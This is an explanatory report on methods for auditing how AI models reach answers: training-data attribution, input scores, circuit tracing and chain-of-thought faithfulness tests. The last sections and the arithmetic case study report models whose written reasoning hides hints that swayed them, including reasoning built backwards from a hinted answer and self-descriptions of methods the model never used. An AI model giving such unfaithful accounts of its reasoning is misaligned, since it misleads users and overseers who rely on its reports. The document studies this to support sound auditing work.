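| Similar-text retrieval | Closeness in wording or meaning | Resemblance | Corpus |
| Exact matching | Shared runs of words | Resemblance | Searchable index of the corpus |
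| Source tags | The model's prediction of which data set an answer belongs to | Learned association | Tags added during training |

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. One training step on a document moves the weights by −η · g, where η is the step size, so it changes the loss on the surgeon's answer by about −η · (g_answer · g). If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document makes the answer more likely. This still estimates a causal effect, but it is the effect of one extra step on the finished model, which may differ from the document's effect when the model was originally trained on it.

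To test methods that trace an answer to the training data, researchers plant facts whose source they know. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could have learned these facts only from the planted documents. If N documents teach a fact, the method's score is the share of them that appear among its N highest-ranked documents.

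As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the score of TRAK, a well-known method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and that of EK-FAC, an approximate influence function, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the question's format lowered TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25, an ordinary keyword search from the 1990s, did well throughout because the invented names were unique. Real drug names are not unique, and a common dose appears in far more than 50 documents.

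Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two habits. Methods usually average over every word in a document, though only a few words carry the fact. And the standard loss shrinks the gradient at exactly those words:

gradient of standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word and the log-odds loss is −log[p/(1 − p)]. A model that has learned a fact well might predict its key word with p = 0.99, which cuts that word's gradient to a hundredth of its log-odds value. Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring words raised plain gradient similarity from 0.01 to a perfect 1.00 in one of the hardest settings. Across six methods, the average gains ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

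The team also removed top-ranked documents from an existing benchmark and retrained the model, because a perfect score at finding planted documents doesn't prove that deleting them would matter. With the two changes, removing the documents EK-FAC chose cut the model's factual accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% before. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that also suggests a few words matter more than whole documents. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while suppressing about 2% of individual tokens reduced it four- to tenfold.

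### Training on the answer

Berdoz and colleagues' method computes how making the answer more or less likely affects the model's loss on each training passage, rather than how each passage affects the answer. It makes two copies of the model and trains one for ten steps to make the answer more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. It then runs every training passage through both copies and ranks the passages by how much their loss differs between the two.

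The reversal works, to the extent that it does, because the similarity of two gradients doesn't depend on their order. If training on a passage makes an answer more likely, training on the answer should also make the passage more predictable. This is still a hypothesis for larger changes to the weights. Because the method uses the absolute difference, the ranking mixes passages that made the answer more likely with passages that made it less likely.

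The team tested it on two GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and the other on 2 million tokens of literature. The main score was the percentage change in the answer's probability after one extra training step on the top-ranked passages. With ten Wikipedia passages, the method scored 78%, keyword search 57% and random passages 9%. With only one passage, keyword search scored higher than the new method (159% against 134%). On literary style, where shared words help less, the new method scored 471% with 20 passages, against 259% for the best alternative. Because this score doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never seen a passage, the team also retrained from scratch without the top passages. Removing the passages chosen by the new method raised the loss most, but this check covered only four generated texts.

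Tracing each answer requires two full passes over the corpus. A pass that only computes losses takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of a training pass, so tracing one answer could take about two-thirds as much computation as training the model once. Berdoz and colleagues themselves call this impractical for industrial models. Better software helps a little. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for gradient-based attribution, runs on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries.

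### Text that resembles the answer

Searching the corpus for similar text takes much less computation. A program turns the answer and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the closest documents. But similarity doesn't show that a document influenced the answer, and the search can miss influential documents that don't resemble it. In an example from Luo and colleagues, one supposedly helpful training example for the question of how long it will be before AI takes over the world was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The topics are unrelated, but both share the lesson that some questions can't be answered.

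In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested whether searches could find the training documents that support an AI model's answer, rather than documents that only resemble it. They trained nine models, with about 1 to 8 billion weights each, on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and rewritten versions of them. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's topic, name and style but deleted or altered the facts needed for the answer. A search succeeded if a true source appeared in its top ten results. On plainly worded questions, the best of eleven standard searches succeeded 56% of the time, and a ranking program they trained on known pairs of answers and sources succeeded 77% of the time. On indirect questions, the figures fell to 12% and 18%. A real auditor would have billions of documents to search and no known pairs to train on.

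A successful search in this test finds a document in the model's training data that supports the answer. It does not show that the answer depended on that document, and Li and colleagues warn against treating a high rank as definitive proof of causation.

Exact matching, a stricter test, looks up runs of words from the answer in an index of the training data. A match proves that the words were in the training data, which a similarity score cannot do. Longer matches are stronger evidence that the matched text caused the answer. When a model reproduces pages of a novel, as in the extraction experiments described earlier, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. But a short sentence such as "Reduce the dose in patients with renal impairment" could match thousands of documents, and the one that influenced the answer may have used other words.

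*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested whether resemblance could stand in for influence, which takes more computation to estimate. It compared twelve methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, using samples of 1,000 documents. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity of meaning. The paper also measured how often one method could predict which of two documents another would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. For methods from different families, accuracy passed 65% only when both compared text, one by words and the other by meaning.

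This complicates an audit because two honest auditors could give the surgeon different lists for the same answer. A company in a dispute could also pick the method whose list suits it, a risk that Schoenegger and Roth themselves raise.

### Source tags

A developer can also try to make a model's answers traceable from the start, during training. In *DEBUGLM* (March 2026), Mo, Liu and colleagues gave each of five training data sets its own tag. They then trained the model on two versions of every example, an ordinary one and one that began with a special trigger and ended with the tag of the example's data set. When a developer later puts the trigger before a question, the model gives its answer followed by a tag.

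Two models with 8 billion weights gave the right tag about 96% of the time on held-out questions. On a set of medical questions, they did so 97.5% and 98% of the time. A separate classifier with only 1 billion weights, which labelled the models' answers, did slightly better, at about 98%. Since a separate program can identify the data set that well, a correct tag may show only that the model can classify the question.

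Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect more than the wording of an answer. When they forced the models to answer with a single letter, tagging accuracy stayed high, while the accuracy of methods that matched the answer's text collapsed. But the tagged model still sees the question, so it could recognize the data set from that. Tagging accuracy measures how often the tag names the data set that the question belongs to. It doesn't measure whether the answer would have changed without that data set, which is the leave-one-out question.

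Like models that engineers design to be interpretable, this system has to be in place before training, so it cannot help with a model that already exists. Its tags are also coarse. The surgeon could not tell from a tag such as "medical questions" which edition of the guideline influenced the answer. Mo and colleagues tested finer tags, using 199 for individual fictional authors, but they leave open whether the approach would scale to millions of overlapping sources.

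### When training has several stages

A commercial model first learns from text, then usually from sample conversations, and then through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own attempts and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The wrong dose may come from one stage and the habit of stating it without a caveat from another.

Mo and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that attribution becomes unstable when goals and data shift between stages. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this claim directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. He taught the model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first through ten examples and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded some attempts containing the reply. Because he chose which attempts to reward, he knew what had caused the model to learn the reply.

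He confirmed this in a closely matched earlier version of the experiment by removing all the rewarded attempts at once and retraining the model. The rate of the planted reply fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, and removing the same number of random attempts changed nothing.

The methods that needed less compute did worse. They identified the training steps responsible with a precision of about 40%, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking steps by the size of their gradient, with no reference to the planted reply, did about as well. Within the steps that had changed the model, no method did meaningfully better than chance. Nautiyal then tried to pick out individual attempts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one direction-based method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three runs, and its 0.62 dropped to 0.53 when he generated fresh attempts from the second model. A developer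 who ran the analysis once could have concluded either that it worked or that it didn't. The test covered only one small model and one artificial habit, but the setup made the methods' task easier, since a real fault rarely has such a concentrated cause.

Reinforcement learning also breaks an assumption behind most of these estimates, that the rest of the training data stays the same when one item is removed. *RL-IF* (2026) explains that removing one attempt changes the model, which then writes different attempts and learns from those. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that replaying the recorded data without one item is not enough to measure that item's effect, because the recording keeps later attempts that would have been different.

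### What a list of passages is good for

Suppose the developer runs the best available method and sends the surgeon ten influential passages. She might recognize one as part of an outdated edition of the guideline, or notice that all ten concern patients with healthy kidneys. Either would be a good reason to look up the dose. Similarly, a financial analyst could notice that last year's annual report influenced a profit figure. Both experts would be using their own knowledge to judge text they can read.

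She could not safely draw the opposite conclusion if nothing on the list looked wrong, because the true source may be missing from it. In Li and colleagues' test, the best ranking program missed the true source for 23% of the plain questions and 82% of the indirect ones. If a passage looks irrelevant, like the one about Alice, she cannot tell whether it influenced the answer indirectly or the method made a mistake. The list also covers only what the weights contributed. If the model took the dose from a trial that the search had just supplied, the ten training passages may have little to do with it. Opening the current guideline is also a quicker way to decide what to prescribe than reading any of the passages.

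The list is more useful to the developer, who can correct or remove a document. But Matlin and colleagues caution that an understandable pattern in the influential passages may not be why the model depended on them, so the developer still has to test the change.

Outsiders usually cannot produce such a list, because gradient methods need the model's weights and every method that ranks training documents needs the documents. Hohensinner and colleagues conclude that researchers can investigate the link between weights and documents only when a developer discloses both. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, which is one reason researchers use them. If the weights are open but the corpus is secret, an auditor can compute the gradient of an answer but has no training documents to compare it with. With a closed model she has neither weights nor documents, and OpenAI's public summary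 of its training data names no particular source. She could still find support for the dose in the medical literature, but that would not show where the model got it.

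## Computational tests: tracing an answer through the model's internal steps

An investigator who cannot trace a dose to the training data can still study what the model did after the surgeon typed her question. The simplest methods score each input by estimating how much it raised or lowered the output. Banks already use these methods on models that predict whether a borrower will default, and it is easier to see how they work there than in a chatbot.

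### Dividing a credit risk between two inputs

Suppose a lender's model predicts an applicant's risk of default from whether she has a low income and whether she has defaulted before. It predicts a 5% risk for anyone without a past default, whatever their income. A past default raises the prediction to 40%, or to 60% if the applicant also has a low income. Of the lender's last 100 applicants, 60 had neither problem, 30 had only a past default, 10 had both, and nobody had only a low income. The average prediction was therefore 21%. A new applicant with both problems wants to know why her prediction is 39 points above the average.

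The Shapley value can divide those 39 points just as it divided the blame between two faults: it adds her two facts in every possible order and averages how far each one moves the prediction. For this it needs a prediction based on her income alone. One accepted way to get it is to keep her low income and borrow the missing credit history from each of the 100 applicants in turn. Forty of them had defaulted, so the result is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 5 = 27%. Her past default alone gives 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42%. Then

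income = ½ × [(27 − 21) + (60 − 42)] = 12 points

past default = ½ × [(42 − 21) + (60 − 27)] = 27 points

The shares add up to exactly 39 points, which is much of the method's appeal. The averaging matters because the two facts interact. Low income adds 6 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second. Models with more inputs need far more computation. Seventeen inputs have 131,072 possible combinations, so programs such as SHAP, the best-known implementation, often use only a sample of them.

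### Two accepted answers

Sixty of the 100 borrowed histories turn the applicant into someone with a low income and no past default, and the lender has never seen such a person. A second accepted method avoids this by borrowing only from applicants who share the known fact. All ten low-income applicants had defaulted, so her income alone now gives 60%. Among the 40 applicants with a past default, the average prediction is 45%. Then

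income = ½ × [(60 − 21) + (60 − 45)] = 27 points

past default = ½ × [(45 − 21) + (60 − 60)] = 12 points

The model, the applicant and the formula are the same, but the two shares have swapped, and her income is now the main reason for her score.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. The first describes how the model responds to each fact, and the second describes how much each fact reveals to someone who doesn't know the other. In their survey of scoring methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain that the two agree only when the inputs are independent of each other. They think it is usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. They also cite a proof that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

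Experiments don't offer a neutral way to choose between the two methods either. An obvious test is to remove the top-ranked input and measure how much the prediction changes, but the tester has to replace that input with something, and the methods differ on what to use. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible results about which method is most faithful, meaning which one best identifies what produced the output.

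Disagreements of this kind are common. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model from 32,581 loan applications and explained it with SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour on slightly altered copies of an application. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the rank correlation between their orderings was only 0.43, which is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

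Two models that make the same predictions can get different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between such models across 24 data sets, and found that models built from decision trees had systematically different scores from linear models. A lender that replaced its software could therefore make the same decisions as before but give applicants different reasons for them.

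The specialists who run these tools have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a follow-up study with 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses showed that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends showing users the disagreement. On a credit data set, its three methods agreed about the youngest applicants, but at other ages one found almost no effect where the other two found a clear one. *XALIGN* would mark those ages as uncertain. That seems honest, although methods that share an assumption can agree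 and still all be misleading.

### Heat maps

For an image, the inputs are pixels, and the scores become a heat map, a coloured layer that marks the pixels with the most influence. Suppose a model examines a chest X-ray and reports a collapsed lung. The simplest heat map uses the gradient, which here is the rate at which the score for "collapsed lung" changes as a pixel gets brighter. A more elaborate method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference image, often a completely black one, and fades the X-ray in step by step:

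score of a pixel = (its brightness − its brightness in the reference) × average gradient along the way

These scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the X-ray and the black image. But if a pixel is also black in the X-ray, the bracket is zero, and so is the score, however much the model relied on that pixel. Because air looks dark on an X-ray, the map could leave blank part of the region where a radiologist would look for the collapse. A different reference, such as a blurred copy of the X-ray, could colour that part in. Sarpong and Commey also cite experiments in which deliberate manipulation produced almost any heat map while barely changing the prediction.

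A heat map shows which pixels influenced the model's answer, but not what the model detected in them. A bright patch at the edge of the lung could mean that the model detected the collapse, or that it detected a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung.

The same methods can score the words in the surgeon's question. A high score for "failing kidneys" would show that the phrase affected the dose, but not the steps in between.

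### Replacing the parts that nobody can read

Circuit tracing attempts to recover those steps. Anthropic published it in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

Language models contain neurons, small units that each combine many numbers into one. Ameisen and colleagues considered them poor units for an explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They trained a second network to imitate the neurons' combined output with a different set of units, called features. Its training minimized

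imitation error + λ × (penalty for active features)

where λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty keeps most features switched off at any moment, and the few that remain active tend to have a recognizable meaning. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

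They then run a single prompt and draw a graph of what influenced what. For any two active features,

influence = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

and the influences on a feature add up to its total input. The sums work only because the method copies two things from the original model without explaining them. One is the attention pattern, which determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point. The other is the error, meaning whatever the imitation got wrong. Even short prompts can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the weakest. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers group the remaining features by hand.

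The graph describes an imitation of the model, so researchers still have to test it on the real one. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph's main path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a second path went straight from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

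Haiku gives the correct answer, 95. The graph shows parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. Another handles only the last digits, where a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written and learned to do sums by a separate process.

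Interventions support the traced account, though not in every detail. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

More recent work suggests that models can report on some of their internal states. According to a summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's July 2026 paper found that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and a much larger volume of automatic processing beneath them. The arithmetic in Haiku was presumably part of that automatic processing. A financial analyst who asks an assistant how it worked out a growth rate may therefore get a textbook method that the model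 never used.

### A traced diagnosis and the unexplained remainder

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a medical answer. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check. Haiku proposed visual disturbances. In the graph, her symptoms, and above all her pregnancy, led to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt had not named, and those led to features for its typical signs. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku instead proposed asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile-duct and gallbladder disorders, which the graph had shown as the alternative diagnosis.

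A doctor could follow that chain. But the case was a textbook one, and the researchers warn against using it to justify trusting medical answers without experts. Their graph for a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles was harder to interpret. The model proposed asking about chest pain, which is a good way to tell two heart conditions apart, but the researchers could not work out whether the model had compared the two conditions.

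These examples are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says each circuit takes a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words. A graph usually explains a single token of the output. The surgeon would need only the graph for the dose, but her prompt would include a guideline and two trials, which run to thousands of words.

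Even a successful graph leaves a lot out. The imitation of Haiku had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. On a smaller research model, the imitation alone predicted the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases, with the easiest cases excluded. The graph shows what the imitation misses as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no traceable causes. In one test, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what triggered the refusal.

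The copied attention patterns hide other steps. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer back to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Finding the right row of a dosing table in a retrieved guideline is probably the same kind of step. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added explanations of attention to the graphs.

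### Cheaper labels and more readable neurons

This labour became much cheaper in 2026. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model name and group the features, which can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. The model's work cost between 3 and 61 cents. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using a Google model with 2 billion weights, the program found the intermediate state or country 97 times.

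It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure, so they would probably not have revealed what the addition example shows. The team also ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, had another model select the ten most interesting graphs, read those ten, and found two worth presenting. For models that process images as well as text, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit.

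Other researchers question whether the imitation is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's own neurons give explanations about as compact as those from one common kind of learned feature. Tracing the neurons directly avoids the imitation's errors. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that most neurons are readable. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 32 billion weights, his preliminary figure is roughly 90%, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately.

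Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers this important work but points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, since it may play another role in combination with others. Learned features once looked just as promising, but Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that many features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. An auditor who knew the main meaning of most neurons would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce one dose.

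### Models with named concepts

The company Guide Labs builds named concepts into its model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights. A labelling system called Atlas first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts, passage by passage, to create the model's training data.

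Steerling-8B processes text through ordinary layers, which produce a long list of numbers. Most language models compute a score for every possible word directly from that list. Steerling-8B first passes it through a concept module, which rewrites it as a sum, so that each word's score is also a sum:

score of a word = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A named concept's contribution to a word's score is its strength in the passage multiplied by the weight linking it to that word. In a made-up example, the word "reduced" in a dosing answer might score 6, with 3 from "kidney disease", 1 from "drug dosing" and 2 from the unnamed concepts and the remainder. This breakdown is exact, whereas circuit tracing gives only an approximate one. A developer can also set "kidney disease" to zero, which lowers the score to 3, and see what the model then writes.

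But the exact sum covers only the last step, not how the earlier layers arrived at "kidney disease", and the concept module holds just 4% of the model's weights. Users can look further back by scoring the input words. Steerling-8B's design helps with the problem of missing inputs from the credit example. It was trained to fill in hidden words, so its training included blanks, whereas the lender had never seen the low-income applicant. The developers also suggest retrieving similar passages from the training data, but a similar passage did not necessarily cause the answer.

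Madsen and colleagues trained models across a thousandfold range of computing power to test whether a readable model must be weaker, as many researchers have assumed. The concept module reduced performance slightly, but the reduction did not grow with scale, and larger models were better at predicting concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, which is good evidence that readability does not greatly weaken a model of that size. Nobody has yet shown that the trend holds for models as large as Kimi K2, which has about 125 times as many weights.

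### What a doctor or analyst could do with the output

| Method | What the expert receives | How it could affect the decision | Who must translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input scores | Points for each fact | Can expose a wrong or irrelevant fact | A data scientist, who explains how the method treats missing facts |
| Heat map | A coloured image | Can expose reliance on the wrong area | An engineer, who explains the reference image |
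| Circuit tracing | A graph of labelled features | Can expose a faulty step, if the trace succeeds | A researcher with access to the weights |
| Named concepts | Concepts with their shares | Can expose a missing concept | The developer, who defined the labels |

A credit analyst can use the first method without knowing any game theory. If past default accounts for 27 points and the applicant has never defaulted, the record is wrong and the analyst can reject the score. Likewise, a surgeon who sees that "kidney disease" contributed nothing to a dose has a reason to check the dose.

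The opposite finding, that the model relied on relevant information, is much weaker evidence that its answer is right. A method can attribute a large share of the answer to "kidney disease" even when the dose comes from an outdated guideline, and a heat map can centre on the lung even when the diagnosis is wrong. All four methods therefore give an expert better grounds to doubt an answer than to accept it.

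A language model could do the translating, but Pratama and Tseng found that this can introduce new errors. Their system gave a model with 2.7 billion weights the four most important factors behind a credit decision, each with its direction, and told it to write a short explanation. In the case they audited, the model described three of the four as raising the risk when the scores showed that they lowered it. A loan officer who saw only the fluent text could not have noticed. This was one case with a small model, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen. Pratama and Tseng conclude that lenders must check the text against the scores, and a simple program could compare the directions.

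Circuit tracing also depends on access to the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that anyone can use on popular open-weight models. If the surgeon's assistant runs on a closed model, only the developer can trace how it arrived at the dose she needs to prescribe today.

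## Controlled experiments: whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

The surgeon can read a model's chain of thought because, unlike weights or a graph of features, it is ordinary prose. It is the only trace a non-specialist could follow unaided from the question to the dose. If it were accurate, it could serve as an audit record. She might read that the model took the dose from a trial and never considered the patient's failing kidneys, and reject the answer.

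Many researchers already rely on a model's written reasoning to show how it reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, the method or safety argument would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. The share was higher in medical AI, at 14 of 35 papers.

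Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer. It can fall short by leaving out something that changed the answer or by including steps that made no difference. Researchers use different experiments to test for each fault.

### The hint test

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers introduce one themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. Then they ask the same question with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model stays with B or moves to D, they set the case aside. If it switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the model's written reasoning should mention the hint if it is faithful.

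Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of them. Then

faithfulness rate = mentions / switches = 30 / 100 = 30%

In the other 70 cases, the text justifies C in some other way, and a reader can't tell that the model would have chosen B without the hint. The rate doesn't show how often a model follows hints. A model that switched on only 10 questions and mentioned the hint in 3 would also score 30%, though it would have misled its readers far less often. A few switches may also be due to chance, since models respond with some randomness. If 10 of the 70 switches where the model didn't mention the hint would have happened anyway, the hint had no influence to report in those cases, and the rate rises to 30/90, or 33%.

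Barez and colleagues describe the best-known early version, a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic tried explicit hints on two newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, about 39%.

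In one case, researchers could compare the written reasoning with the model's internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how a model added 36 and 59, also gave it a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing 0.8 because that value leads to 4.

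These hints are artificial, but doctors include similar ones in their questions without meaning to, as when a surgeon types "my colleague suggested 40 mg, is that right?"

### Twelve models with readable reasoning

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from general and graduate-level exams and six kinds of hint. The five hints that added text produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation, since two models of the same size, 32 billion weights, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

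DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test. This difference is not good evidence that models have improved. Young gives three likely reasons for it: his hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Even at the higher rate, the reasoning left out the hint in about one case in four, which makes it a poor basis for an audit.

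The finished answer mentions the hint far less often than the reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched 10,506 cases from the same runs for hint-related keywords, checking the reasoning and the answer shown to the user separately. In 55.4% of cases the keywords appeared only in the reasoning, while 32.4% had them in both texts, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they appeared in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and in none of the 819 answers.

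Because both papers use the same runs, the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The keyword search is also crude. Its lists include "source" and "consistent", which turn up in ordinary reasoning, and the reasoning has more chances of a match because it is much longer than the answer. The true gap may be smaller than 55.4%, but loose keywords can't explain why 819 answers had no matches.

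### What counts as a mention

The faithfulness score depends heavily on how one decides whether a text acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three classifiers judged the same 10,276 switches. A search for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge whatever the search missed raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

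The overall rates hide much larger differences between kinds of hint:

| What the hint claims | Rate by search plus panel | Rate by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose it in an earlier chat | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects it | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives it | 88.4% | 79.4% |

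With the professor hint, a typical text mentions that the professor suggested B, then presents B as also the result of a careful analysis of the chemistry. The phrase search counts this as faithful because it mentions the professor, while Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because it presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter reading seems better for an audit, because the model had given a different answer before the professor was mentioned, which makes the claim of an independent analysis doubtful. Still, the mention is useful to the surgeon because it warns her that a colleague's suggestion may have affected the dose.

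The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the search-and-panel classifier and seventh with Sonnet. A hospital that compared two products using faithfulness rates from different studies could easily pick the wrong one. These cases have no human labels, so nobody can say which classifier is most accurate.

### Steps that made no difference

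Researchers test whether the written steps matter by interfering with them. They may cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer. If the answer is the same as before, the model did not need the rest of the text. Or they insert a mistake, such as a wrong sum, and let the model continue. If the final answer doesn't change, it did not depend on that sum. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that these experiments are complementary, because truncation tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while an inserted mistake tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next.

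Barez and colleagues give the example of a model explaining that the square root of 144 is 12. After researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12, presumably because it could reach the number by another route. When an edit does change the answer, that doesn't prove the model relied on the edited step, because the altered text may be unlike anything the model would write, and that alone could change the answer.

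Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided editing. They let a model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it:

importance of a step = share reaching the original answer with the step − share reaching it without the step

In one geometry problem, two steps read almost alike, both starting with the thought that there might be an error. One had an importance of zero, while in the other the model found a wrong sign, which raised the share from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. Steps like the second were rare, and in the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, only about 2% of steps shifted the share by more than 10 percentage points.

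The team then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The best of them scored about a ninth of what was achievable. These were small models solving maths problems, so the figures may not carry over to a large model answering a clinical question. People seem to do no better. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), participants asked which step had influenced a later one were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The surgeon could read every line of the reasoning carefully and still not find the step that determined the dose.

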